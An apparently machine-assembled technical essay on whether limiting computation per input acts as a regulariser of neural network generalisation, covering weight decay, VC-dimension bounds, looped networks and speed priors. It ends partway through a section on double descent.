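# Computation per input as a regulariser of neural network generalisation

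## The question, and how parameters differ from computation per input

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Training adjusts the network's weights, also called parameters, to lower its error on a collection of examples. Engineers can limit a network's parameter count, which is the number of distinct trained weights it stores, or its computation per input, which is the number of arithmetic operations it performs to process one input. Statisticians have long treated a limit on parameters as a guard against memorising the training examples. Whether a limit on computation per input gives similar protection is a separate question, and is harder to test because the two quantities rise and fall together in ordinary networks.

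### Generalisation and regularisers

Training error is a network's average error on the examples it trained on. Users care about its error on new examples. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that nobody can calculate this error exactly, because it is an average over a distribution that nobody fully knows. Practitioners estimate it by holding back some examples as a test set. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. A small gap is not enough by itself. A network that gets 30% of examples wrong in both training and testing has no gap, but it is far worse than one with 0% training error and 5% test error, which has a gap of five percentage points.

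A regulariser is a constraint, penalty or training bias that improves performance on unseen data, often at some cost in fit to the training data. Weight decay is the standard example. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* motivates it with a model that takes a weighted sum of the readings of two thermometers standing side by side. Weights of 1 and 1 give almost the same output as weights of 501 and −499, so long as the thermometers agree. If they differ by a tenth of a degree, the second pair of weights throws the output off by about 50. Weight decay adds a penalty to the training loss (the error measure that training lowers):

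loss + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum of squares is 2 for the modest weights and 500,002 for the extreme ones, so even a tiny λ favours the modest pair. In practice the penalty shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, which is why it is called weight decay.

The same chapter fits a model with 200 weights to 300 noisy examples. Because of the noise, the true weights would score a loss of 0.5, and a model that ignored its inputs would score 1.5. Without the penalty, training loss fell to between 0.2 and 0.3, so the model was fitting noise. Its loss on held-out examples after 50 passes over the data was between 1.1 and 1.8 across four software versions of the experiment. With the penalty, held-out loss ended between 0.75 and 1.04, but the unpenalised model had reached 0.81 to 1.03 after only two or three passes. Stopping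 training then would have achieved nearly all of the gain, so any proposed regulariser, including a limit on computation, should be compared with early stopping.

In language models, strong weight decay helps when data are scarce and hurts when overfitting is no threat. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained models at ordinary weight decay and at ten times that strength. When the models saw each piece of text only once, strong decay gave a worse loss at every training budget. When the text repeated, strong decay cut the fitted overfitting coefficient by about 70% and gave a better loss once the budget was large enough. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, used only 200 million tokens (word fragments) of text. At the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse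 than one with 600 million, but the larger model did better when weight decay was about 30 times stronger. If a limit on computation regularises in the same sense, its benefit should also be largest where data are scarce.

It is less clear why weight decay helps. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, found that it does not always put complicated functions out of reach. They trained networks on images with random labels, which a network can only memorise, and some still fitted the labels perfectly with weight decay on, though AlexNet did not. They concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling error on new data. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* suggests that weight decay may instead make training favour functions that happen to suit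 real data, while leaving the others reachable. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) notes that researchers also value it for keeping training stable. A limit on computation could help by ruling out complicated functions, by favouring suitable ones or by stabilising training, and we could not tell which from a better test score alone.

### Counting weights and operations

A layer that receives 1,000 numbers and produces 1,000 numbers has 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million weights, because each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the layer performs about 2 million operations per input. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also counts a multiplication and its addition as two floating-point operations, or FLOPs. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) applies this rule to whole models, so an ordinary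 language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token.

That rule holds because an ordinary network uses each weight exactly once per input. It fails for other arrangements of the same layer.

| Network | Distinct weights | Operations per input |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, used once | 1 million | 2 million |
| Four distinct layers in sequence | 4 million | 8 million |
| One layer applied four times | 1 million | 8 million |
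| Four alternative layers, one chosen per input | 4 million | 2 million |

The network that applies one layer four times is a looped network, and the one that chooses among alternatives is a mixture of experts. Language models of both kinds exist. Choosing adds little computation. A selector that scores four alternatives from 1,000 inputs needs 4,000 weights and about 8,000 operations, or 0.4% of the operations needed to run the chosen layer. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) likewise treats the computation that extra experts add as negligible.

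Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, treat parameters and computation per example as two separate dimensions of a model's capacity. Which model looks more efficient can depend on which of the two is measured. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, compared ordinary transformers (the standard design for language models) with the Universal Transformer, which is a looped design, and the Switch Transformer, which is a mixture of experts. The Universal Transformer looked good for its parameter count but poor for the number of operations it used, and the reverse was true of the Switch Transformer. Dehghani and colleagues criticise the habit of calling a comparison fair because the two models have the same number of parameters.

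Operations per input differ from speed, which also depends on memory access and on how much of the work can run in parallel. They also differ from the total computation used in training, which is the computation per input multiplied by the number of examples, so a network that uses few operations per input can still need an enormous amount of computation to train.

### Ways to limit computation

A fixed cap sets the same maximum computation for every input, in training and in use. In a network with four layers, no input can pass through more than four, so training can only find functions that four layers can compute. A penalty during training works more like weight decay. The maximum is higher, but the training loss includes a penalty term for each step the network takes, so an extra step lowers the loss only where it reduces the error by more than that term. A stopping rule applied at inference,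 when the trained network is in use, halts the computation once some signal, often the network's confidence in an intermediate prediction, crosses a threshold.

An inference-time stopping rule cannot change what the network learned, because it acts after training has ended. The weights were trained only on the error of the full-length computation, with no term for stopping. The rule leaves every intermediate result up to the stopping point unchanged, but it can raise or lower test error by changing which intermediate answer the network outputs.

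This changes if the main network is trained to be stopped partway through. In early exit, engineers attach small output layers, called internal classifiers, at intermediate points in a network so that it can answer from there. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) distinguishes separate training, which freezes the main network before fitting the internal classifiers, from joint training, which trains everything together on a weighted sum of the losses at all the exits. Under joint training, an error at the second layer's exit directly changes the first two layers, so they learn to support both early and late answers. Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*, found both regimes suboptimal and proposed training the main network first and then the whole system together. If a study reports only that it used early exit, readers therefore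 can't tell whether the limit on computation could have shaped the main network's weights.

Early exit also differs from early stopping, the older technique of ending training after fewer passes over the data. Early stopping does not change the computation per input.

### What counts as generalising

The definition of the generalisation gap assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Dive into Deep Learning stresses that without this assumption, or another that connects the two distributions, training performance implies nothing about new data. Researchers also use "generalisation" for performance on a changed distribution (out-of-distribution generalisation), as when a network trained on one hospital's X-rays is tested on another's. They also use it for extrapolation, which is performance on inputs longer or harder than any in training, as when a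 network trained on five-digit sums has to add twenty-digit numbers.

The same limit can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. Suppose a network adds numbers by passing the carry along one digit per step. A cap of five steps still lets it add five-digit numbers, and might rule out some ways of memorising the sums, but it makes the same method impossible on twenty digits. With the X-rays, the limit's effect depends largely on which features are quick to compute. If a hospital stamp in the corner of the image predicts the diagnosis in the training data, a tight limit could make the network more likely to read the stamp than examine the lungs. The same limit could help if the misleading pattern takes more computation to detect than the disease does.

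### The hypothesis and a fair test of it

The strong form of the hypothesis is that networks generalise better when they use less computation per input, other things equal. The weak form is that they generalise better when they use the right amount of computation for each input than when they use a fixed amount for all inputs. Under the strong form, if a looped layer with 1 million weights fits the training data equally well with two applications or with four, the version with two should do better on unseen data. The weak form doesn't predict that less computation is better, so it could be true of a network that uses more computation on average than the fixed network it is compared with.

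Evidence for the weak form is therefore not evidence for the strong one. To support the strong form, the adaptive network should beat the best single fixed amount of computation, not just the largest, and it should choose the amount without access to the correct answer. Picking the best stopping point for each input after seeing the label will always match or beat every fixed stopping point.

The main difficulty is keeping other things equal. A fair test needs networks with the same number of parameters. Cutting a network from four distinct layers to one reduces its operations per input from 8 million to 2 million, but it also reduces its weights from 4 million to 1 million, and either change could explain a smaller generalisation gap. Changing only the number of times a looped layer runs avoids this problem, because the number of weights stays the same.

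The networks must also be trained with the same loss terms. Internal classifiers add terms to the loss, and these can help even if no input exits early. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) describes an image classifier with an extra output branch partway through. Training progressed almost identically with and without the branch until near the end, when the network with the branch became slightly more accurate. The paper attributes this to the branch acting as a regulariser. An early-exit network may therefore beat a plain one because of the added losses, so it should be compared with the same network, trained in the same way, with every input running to the last layer.

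Equal training data means the same examples and the same number of passes over them. Researchers often hold total training compute constant instead, which favours networks that use less computation per input. A network that uses 2 million operations per input gets through four times as many examples as one that uses 8 million, and more data improves generalisation whatever the architecture. Abnar and colleagues found that mixtures of experts with a smaller share of active parameters did better at fixed training compute, and they attribute this partly to the additional tokens.

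Equal fit is harder to arrange, since a regulariser often works by fitting the training data less closely. A computation-limited network with a higher training error and a smaller gap between training and test error may be underfitting. If its test error is also lower, the limit is useful, but early stopping or stronger weight decay might have worked just as well. Comparing networks at the same training error tests more specifically whether the limit selects a better function from those that fit equally well.

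In a related comparison, Abnar and colleagues looked at models with the same loss on text like their training data. The share of inactive experts made no difference to performance on language understanding, commonsense and world knowledge. On reading comprehension, models with fewer active parameters did worse, which is evidence against the strong form. Abnar and colleagues suggest that less computation at inference may be the cause, but say that this needs further analysis. Models with the same loss can have different parameter counts, so the comparison cannot show that computation alone caused the deficit.

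## Capacity bounds that count operations per input

Learning theory gives one reason to expect that limiting computation per input will narrow the generalisation gap. A network that can produce only a few patterns of answers has few ways to memorise its training labels, and the number of patterns depends on its operations as well as its parameters. The argument uses a measure of capacity called the VC dimension.

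### VC dimension and the generalisation gap

The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of a class of yes-or-no functions is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For a neural network, the class contains every function the network can compute with some setting of its weights.

A network that takes two numbers and answers yes on one side of a straight line in the plane can produce all 8 possible labellings of three points at the corners of a triangle. Four points at the corners of a square have 16 possible labellings, but the network can produce only 14 because no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. No other arrangement of four points allows more, so the network's VC dimension is three. Anthony and Bartlett (1999), in *Neural Network Learning*, prove that a network of this kind with n inputs has a VC dimension of n + 1, which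 is also its number of adjustable parameters.

Once the number of points exceeds the VC dimension, the share of labellings the class can produce shrinks quickly. If no three points are in a row, lines can produce 92 of the 1,024 labellings of ten points, and 9,902 of the roughly 10³⁰ labellings of a hundred points. A line that fits a hundred training labels therefore probably reflects a real pattern.

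The same counting limits the generalisation gap. A single function's error on a random sample is usually close to its error on new data, but a search through many functions can turn up one that fits the sample by luck. The fewer labellings the class can produce, the fewer chances there are for this to happen. For a class with VC dimension V and m training examples, Anthony and Bartlett's theorem implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a gap of at most

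√( (8/m) × (V ln(2em/V) + ln(4/δ)) )

where e is about 2.718. For the lines, with V = 3 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 16 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 2 points with a million. It holds for any distribution of data and any training method.

### The bound in parameters and operations

Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers*, showed that a limit on computation also limits the VC dimension. They considered any program that takes W real-valued parameters and an input, and answers yes or no after at most t steps. Each step can add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers, compare numbers and branch on the result, or output the answer. The VC dimension of such a program is at most 2W(2t + log₂ 8e), or about 4Wt + 9W. Anthony and Bartlett's textbook has a slightly tighter version:

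V ≤ 4W(t + 2)

Many neural networks are programs of this kind. The most common unit, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which takes one comparison.

The proof fixes one input, so that every number the program computes is a formula in the W parameters. Multiplying two formulas adds their degrees, so one step can at most double the degree, as when repeated squaring turns a into a², a⁴ and a⁸. After t steps the degree is at most 2ᵗ. Each comparison depends on whether some polynomial of at most that degree is positive, negative or zero. Because the program can branch, different parameter settings can lead to different comparisons, but t steps allow at most 2ᵗ of them. The signs of these polynomials determine the program's answer for that input, so the signs of at most m × 2ᵗ polynomials determine its answers for m inputs.

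It remains to count the combinations of signs that can occur as the parameters vary. With one parameter, a polynomial of degree D crosses zero at most D times, so N polynomials cut the number line into at most ND + 1 intervals, and no sign changes inside an interval. Warren proved a version for many parameters in 1968, from which Goldberg and Jerrum derive a limit of (8eDN/W)ᵂ combinations. With D = 2ᵗ and N = m × 2ᵗ, the program can produce at most (8e × 4ᵗ × m/W)ᵂ labellings. Labelling m inputs in every way takes 2ᵐ labellings, so, taking logarithms,

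m ≤ W(2t + log₂ 8e) + W log₂(m/W)

The last term grows slowly enough that m must stay below 2W(2t + log₂ 8e). The degree and the number of comparisons grow exponentially with t, but the bound depends on their logarithms, so it grows linearly with t.

The bound for programs in general is tight up to a constant factor. Anthony and Bartlett describe a program that stores training labels in the binary digits of its parameters. Suppose one parameter is 0.1011 in binary, or 0.6875. Doubling it gives 1.375, which is at least 1, so the first digit is 1. Subtracting 1 and doubling again gives 0.75, so the second digit is 0. Two more rounds recover the last two digits. Each round takes a few operations, so a program with W parameters can store t labels in each and look up any of them in time proportional to t. Its VC dimension is therefore at least Wt. Goldberg and Jerrum conclude that the amount of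 information a program can extract from a real number is proportional to the program's running time.

This depends on which operations count as a single step. If a program can compute a sine in one step, a single parameter is enough for an infinite VC dimension. Exponentials are less extreme, and they matter in practice because transformers use them to compute attention. For programs that can also take an exponential in one step, Anthony and Bartlett prove

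V ≤ t²W(W + 19 log₂(9W))

which grows roughly as the square of W × t. The true VC dimension may be much lower. For networks of k sigmoid units (smooth units that use an exponential), their upper bound grows as (kW)², but the best lower bound they knew of grew only as W².

### Comparing cuts in parameters and operations

The bound 4W(t + 2) gives the following ceilings for the four example networks in the first section, if each network ends in a single yes-or-no answer. The last column gives a different ceiling for networks whose weights have only 16 bits each.

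| Network | Weights | Operations per input | Ceiling from operations | Ceiling from 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, used once | 1 million | 2 million | 8 trillion | 16 million |
| Four distinct layers in sequence | 4 million | 8 million | 128 trillion | 64 million |
| One layer applied four times | 1 million | 8 million | 32 trillion | 16 million |
| Four alternative layers, one chosen per input | 4 million | 2 million | 32 trillion | 64 million |

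If a network has four distinct layers, an engineer can cut its parameters fourfold by looping a single layer, or cut its operations fourfold by running only one of the four on each input. Either change lowers the capacity bound from 128 trillion to 32 trillion, so by this measure limiting computation is as effective as limiting parameters.

The t in the bound is the largest number of operations the network performs on any input, not the average. An adaptive network that usually stops after two steps but can run for twenty therefore has the same capacity bound as one that always runs for twenty. A fixed cap on steps lowers the bound, but a penalty that only makes long runs rare doesn't, so the bound doesn't directly support the weak form of the hypothesis.

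The 16-bit column is a more serious problem for the argument. Goldberg and Jerrum observe that W parameters with b binary digits each can define at most 2^(Wb) different functions, so the VC dimension is at most Wb. They set this bound aside because it depends on how a computer represents numbers and doesn't reflect the structure of the class. But engineers do store weights with a fixed number of digits, and with 16 digits this bound is lower than the one from counting operations for any network that performs more than two operations. It also depends only on the number of parameters, so cutting the operations fourfold leaves it at 64 million, while cutting the parameters fourfold lowers it to 16 million. A limit on computation could still reduce the true VC dimension of a 16-bit network, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

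### Depth in ordinary networks

For an ordinary network, t is about 2W, so the upper bound from counting operations is about 8W², regardless of the number of layers. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) found a much smaller upper bound for networks with piecewise linear units, such as ReLU networks. With W weights in L layers, the VC dimension is at most of order WL log W. For the network with four distinct layers, that is about 350 million before a constant factor, compared with 128 trillion from counting operations. The number of sequential steps therefore affects the bound more than the total number of operations does.

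They also proved that some ReLU networks have a VC dimension of at least order WL log(W/L). This lower bound shows that some deep networks can memorise more labels than any shallow network with the same number of weights, which an upper bound alone could not show. The construction again stores labels in the digits of the weights, and each group of five layers reads off several digits and passes the remainder to the next group. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

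The effect of depth also depends on the type of unit. In networks of threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, the VC dimension is of order W log W regardless of the number of layers. A likely reason is that a single 0 or 1 cannot carry the unread digits forward. The position of the weights also matters, because a weight near the input affects every later layer. Bartlett and colleagues therefore replace L in their upper bound with an average depth, which is 2.5 for four layers with equal numbers of weights and closer to 1 if most of the weights are near the output.

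The theorem assumes that every connection has its own weight, so it doesn't directly cover looped networks, which reuse the same weights on each pass. The counting argument still works because every intermediate result is a piecewise polynomial in those W weights. Each additional pass multiplies the number of possible sign patterns by a similar factor, so the upper bound on capacity grows roughly in proportion to W times the number of passes.

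### More passes through the same weights

A lower capacity is useful only if the remaining functions can still fit the data. Tian and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Gains from Looped Estimation under Parameter Budgets*, study both sides of this trade-off by comparing looped networks, which apply one block T times, with untied networks, in which every layer has its own weights. Each network has at most B parameters. Their results cover a simple residual network and a small transformer on four tasks: two kinds of regression, yes-or-no prediction, and estimating a probability distribution. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between the estimated and true distributions, and take the worst case over all target functions with d inputs and a given smoothness s (roughly, the number of derivatives).

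Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the looped network's error with n training examples is

(1/(BT))^(2s/d) + BT/n

The first term is the approximation error, which remains even with the best possible weights. It falls as the number of passes T rises, because more passes let the network represent finer detail. The second term is the estimation error, which comes from fitting the weights to limited data. It rises with T, because small changes in a shared weight build up over repeated passes, so the class contains more distinguishable functions.

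With s = 1, d = 2, a budget of 100 parameters and a million examples, the two terms add up to 0.0101 with one pass, 0.002 with 10 passes and 0.0101 again with 100. The best number of passes is one with only 10,000 examples and 100 with 100 million. These figures omit the constants, so they show the shape of the trade-off but do not predict actual errors. They fit the expectation from weight decay that a regulariser helps most when data are scarce.

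The main theorem holds the budget fixed while the amount of data grows. If the budget is large enough and T grows at the right rate, the looped network's worst-case error falls to zero at nearly the best rate any method could achieve. The best untied network's error stays above a positive constant however much data it receives, even if its width and depth are chosen using the data, because each extra layer uses up parameters. To match the looped network's rate when s = 1 and d = 2, the untied network's budget would have to grow at least as fast as the fourth root of n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

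This result counts against the strong form of the hypothesis. The looped network performs far more operations per input than an untied network with the same budget, and in the limit it generalises better. The formula allows for too many passes, but its rising term is only an upper bound on the estimation error, so it can't show that extra passes do harm.

Tian and Shen also found no such harm in their experiments. They trained residual networks with at most 128 parameters on three artificial regression tasks, and increased the number of passes from 1 to 64. The average error was 37%, 81% and 42% lower at 64 passes than at one. On one task it levelled off after the first increase, and on the other two it fell throughout. However, training continued as the number of passes rose, so some of the improvement may come from longer training. On real data, the looped network had the lowest average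 error on seven of nine regression tasks and three of four classification tasks, though several of the differences were small compared with the noise.

The theorem also relies on very precise weights, because its proof stores a description of the target function in their digits and uses the loop to decode it, much as in the constructions that show the VC bounds are tight. Tian and Shen acknowledge that their networks need increasing precision. With 16-bit weights, a network of fixed size could represent only a fixed number of functions for each T, so its worst-case error could not fall to zero. The theorem also assumes that training comes close to the best possible fit, and leaves open how much computation that takes.

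### Random labels

The random-label experiments in the first section cast doubt on explanations of this kind. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of the Inception image classifier, with 1.6 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. With true labels and no explicit regularisers, it classified 100% of the training images and 86% of the test images correctly. When they replaced the labels with random ones, it still reached 100% on the training images, but its test accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of guessing.

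The network still had the same number of parameters and performed the same operations per input, but the gap grew from 14 percentage points to 90. A capacity bound has to hold for any labels, so for this network and this many images it can't be much below 90 points. It therefore can't explain why the gap was only 14 points with the true labels. The formula given earlier is for yes-or-no answers, but the same reasoning applies to ten classes.

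For the smallest network in the table, the formula requires about 140 billion examples to guarantee a gap below ten points when the ceiling comes from 16-bit weights, and about 70 quadrillion when it comes from operations. Cutting operations fourfold would reduce the second figure about fourfold, but it would still be far larger than any real dataset.

The bounds can also rank networks in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues trained a fully connected network with one hidden layer and 1.2 million parameters on the same images. It fitted 99% of the random labels, but when trained on true labels it classified only 51% of test images correctly, compared with Inception's 86%. Inception has more parameters and uses far more operations per input, because it applies the same weights at many positions in an image. The bound on its capacity is therefore higher, yet it generalises much better. Inception's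 design suits images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computation, but it suggests that the bound may matter little compared with how well the network suits the data. Later work on double descent, in which test error falls again as networks grow past the size needed to fit the training data, is also evidence against judging networks by their capacity.

A tight limit on operations also doesn't prevent memorisation when storage is plentiful. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a program could compute a weighted sum of them in about 6,000 operations. It could then find that sum in a sorted list of the sums for all 50,000 training images, stored with their labels, in about 16 comparisons. As long as no two images have the same sum, the program would reproduce every training label, even if the labels were random. Ordinary image classifiers use far more operations, so a limit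 low enough to prevent memorisation would also exclude them.

*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* distinguishes the full set of functions a network could compute from its effective capacity, which includes only the functions training can reach. Limiting computation might usefully shrink the effective capacity, but the VC bounds apply to the full set.

### Depth and the functions that training finds

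Some work suggests that more computation can make training favour simpler functions. *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (2021) measures simplicity by rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's output varies. Suppose a layer doubles its input along one direction and leaves it unchanged along another. After four applications, the input has grown 16-fold along the first direction and is unchanged along the second, so nearly all the variation in the output lies along the first. Multiplying many matrices tends to have this effect, so deeper networks start out closer to low-rank functions and tend to stay closer during training.

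The same paper describes an experiment that separates this tendency from capacity. Replacing one linear layer with two in a row doesn't change the set of functions the network can compute, yet the extra layers improved test accuracy on CIFAR images and on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Here additional depth during training worked as a regulariser, the opposite of what the strong form predicts. Engineers can merge the extra layers back into one after training, so the improved network need not use any more computation per input than the original.

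Low rank matches only some senses of simplicity. A network that copies its input unchanged follows a very short rule but has the highest possible rank. A bias towards low rank could do harm on tasks that need most of the input to pass through intact.

Other studies suggest that trained networks leave much of their depth unused. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) looks for the earliest layer at which each training example lies closest to the average of its own class. In networks deeper than the task required, adding layers did not keep moving this layer later. Randomising more of the labels did move it later, so memorising used more of the available depth than learning the real pattern. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) examined a 110-layer image classifier with shortcuts that let the input bypass any layer.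 Most of the training signal travelled along paths only 10 to 34 layers long.

If training already favours shallow solutions, a depth cap above what the task needs may change very little. A tighter cap might be a useful regulariser if it makes memorisation harder before it interferes with learning the real pattern. The finding about random labels is the best support for this here, but it comes from observing where networks separate the classes, not from limiting their depth.

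### What survives the objections

Despite these objections, the lower bounds show that depth can add capacity when the number of weights stays the same. A cap on sequential steps can therefore rule out functions that a cap on parameters would allow. The upper bounds can be informative for very small models with plenty of data, as in the example of lines in the plane. For large networks, they give no reason to expect that a particular cut in computation will improve test accuracy.

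Tian and Shen's trade-off implies, more specifically, that the best number of passes through a loop should rise with the amount of data. A test would train the same looped network with different numbers of passes on small and large samples, with equal training for each number of passes. Their experiments varied the sample size but kept the number of passes fixed, so they do not test this. Repeating the runs with random labels would show whether a cap on passes obstructs memorisation in particular. If it does, accuracy on random labels should fall before accuracy on true labels as the cap is tightened.

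## Speed priors: preferring functions that are quick to compute

VC dimension bounds count the patterns of answers a network can produce and treat every pattern alike. A learning method can also start with a prior, which gives each function a probability before the method sees any data, and choose the more probable of two functions that fit equally well. A penalty on computation acts as a prior in favour of quick functions, and it helps as a regulariser only if quick functions tend to work better on new data.

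### Short programs and fast programs

The best-known prior of this kind favours short descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it in a fixed programming language. The simplicity prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, gives each function a probability proportional to 2^(−K), so each additional bit halves the probability. Changing the language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages.

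This prior discourages memorising. A program that stores 1,000 yes-or-no labels one by one needs about 1,000 bits. If a 200-bit rule produces the same labels, its prior probability is about 2⁸⁰⁰ times higher. The essay *From SLT to AIT* gives a corresponding guarantee for a predictor that averages over programs, giving more weight to those that have predicted well so far. The predictor's expected total error over all the examples, measured in bits, exceeds that of the true rule by at most K. The guarantee holds even if new inputs come from a different distribution than earlier ones.

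K takes no account of running time, and nobody can compute it in general, because no procedure can always tell whether a short program will eventually finish. In the 1970s Leonid Levin proposed a measure that charges for time as well:

Kt = the smallest value of (program length + log₂ of running time)

The minimum is over all programs that produce the required output. Doubling the running time adds one bit, so making a program a million times faster offsets about 20 bits of extra length, or two and a half characters of code.

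Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2002 speed prior uses the same idea to define a probability distribution. The definition involves running all programs in rounds. Each round doubles the time available, and each additional bit of length halves a program's share of that time. A 10-bit program that needs 1,024 steps therefore finishes in round 20. Outputs that appear only in later rounds get a lower probability. Unlike the simplicity prior, the speed prior is computable, because programs that never finish contribute nothing and very slow ones contribute little.

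A speed prior's choice between a short slow program and a long fast one depends on how heavily it penalises each step. Suppose three programs all fit 1,024 training examples, each with a 32-bit input and a one-bit answer.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps per input | Length + log₂(steps) | Length + steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule that finds the answer by a long search | 500 | about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) | 540 | about 1.1 trillion |
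| Longer rule with a shortcut | 2,000 | 1,024 | 2,010 | 3,024 |
| Sorted list of the training examples | 33,792 | 16 | 33,796 | 33,808 |

The simplicity prior and Levin's measure both favour the short rule. With a penalty of one bit per step, the rule with the shortcut scores best. Above about 32 bits per step, the list of training examples scores best, although it gives no output for any other input. A penalty on computation can therefore favour a practical rule or pure memorisation, depending on its strength.

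### Running time, circuit size and circuit depth

Running time is the number of sequential steps a program takes. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple operations, called gates, with no loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions. A program can do this with a loop of a few instructions, so it is short but takes about 1,023 steps. A circuit that treats each addition as one gate has a size of 1,023. Its depth is also 1,023 if it adds the numbers one at a time, but 10 if it adds them in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on. For a neural network, computation per input corresponds roughly to circuit size, and the number of layers corresponds to depth.

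A small circuit also has a short description. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, counts at most (3T²)^T circuits with T gates of three basic types, so specifying one with 1,000 gates takes no more than about 21,500 bits. But a short program may need a large circuit, because the program can repeat a loop a million times and the circuit may need separate gates for every repetition. Jacot notes that choosing the smallest circuit that fits the data works less well than choosing the shortest program when the best solution's running time is much greater than its description length.

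In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses "speed prior" for a family of preferences based on circuit size, circuit depth or running time. Running time can be the maximum over all inputs or the average over some distribution of them. Hubinger points out that circuit size has a practical advantage because the number of gates already reflects both running time and program length. A preference based on running time needs a separate penalty for program length, and someone has to choose how to weight the two. Hubinger does not claim that gate count weights them correctly.

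### Lookup tables, unrolled loops and colliding spheres

Hubinger's post gives arguments for and against speed priors, with replies. One objection is that a strong enough penalty on running time or circuit depth produces a lookup table of the training data. Adding a preference for short descriptions avoids this, but any improvement in generalisation may then be due to that preference.

In the comments, one reader objected that a lookup table is not always the shallowest circuit. A circuit can select one of n entries by halving the number of candidates at each level, which takes a depth of order log n, or about 10 levels for 1,024 entries and 20 for a million. A function that returns only the last binary digit of its input needs almost no depth, so a depth penalty would favour it over a table. The reply in the thread was that realistic tasks need more depth than log n, in which case the table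 is still shallower than the correct rule.

Large tables do worse by other measures. A table with no pattern to exploit needs gates almost in proportion to its number of entries, so a penalty on circuit size discourages it. A measure that includes signal travel time also penalises size, because the volume a signal can reach in time t grows only as t³. Even in an ideal three-dimensional machine, looking up an entry in a table a thousand times larger takes about ten times as long.

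A second objection concerns loops. A program that adds numbers digit by digit can use a loop, which checks after each digit whether to continue. A programmer can remove the checks by writing out the loop's instructions as many times as the training examples require. If the longest training sums have five digits, the unrolled program is slightly faster but fails on six-digit sums.

Suppose the loop takes 120 bits and 25 steps for five digits, and the unrolled version takes 500 bits and 20 steps. The loop scores about 125 on Levin's measure and the unrolled version about 504. The unrolled version would score better only if a measure penalised each step by more than 76 bits. A modest penalty on time therefore need not prevent extrapolation. A circuit has no loops, so an ordinary network with a fixed number of layers has to contain every repetition separately, whatever the penalty.

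Hubinger's third example is a simulation of spheres bouncing in a cube. During training, most spheres collide only with the same few neighbours. The simplest rule checks every pair of spheres for collisions, because restricting the checks makes the description longer. A speed prior favours checking only those neighbours, but this rule misses collisions once the spheres mix.

With 100 spheres there are 4,950 pairs. If each sphere has six neighbours, the restricted rule checks only 300 pairs, which is about 16 times faster. On Levin's measure this saves only about four bits, but a plain list of the 300 pairs would take about 3,700 bits. The general rule therefore has the lower total unless the neighbours follow a very regular pattern. At one bit per check, however, the restricted rule has the lower total, because it saves 4,650 bits, more than the list takes.

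Hubinger replies that a circuit-size prior should still learn a rule for collisions at new positions within the same neighbourhood, and that training data with enough mixing would force it to learn the general rule. He also argues that the simplicity prior is an unfair comparison, since nobody can implement it. The mixed spheres come from a different distribution than the training data. On new examples that resemble the training data, the restricted rule could do as well as the general one, so a speed prior could leave ordinary test error unchanged while making out-of-distribution generalisation worse. We can't tell from this thought experiment how often trained networks take such shortcuts.

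Whether quick rules suit the data also depends on what produced the data. Hubinger observes that the laws of quantum mechanics are compact but take a great deal of computation to simulate, which favours the simplicity prior. Brains, however, learn well, and they presumably favour quick rules because they have a great deal of memory but perform serial computation slowly. Evolution also tends to select for energy efficiency, so quick rules may be good models of living things even if they are poor models of particles. Hubinger acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the brain's success comes from its bias towards speed.

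### Double descent

Hubinger's most empirical objection comes from double descent. As networks get larger, test error often falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network is barely large enough to fit all its training data. In *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, Hubinger credits Mikhail Belkin and colleagues with the discovery.

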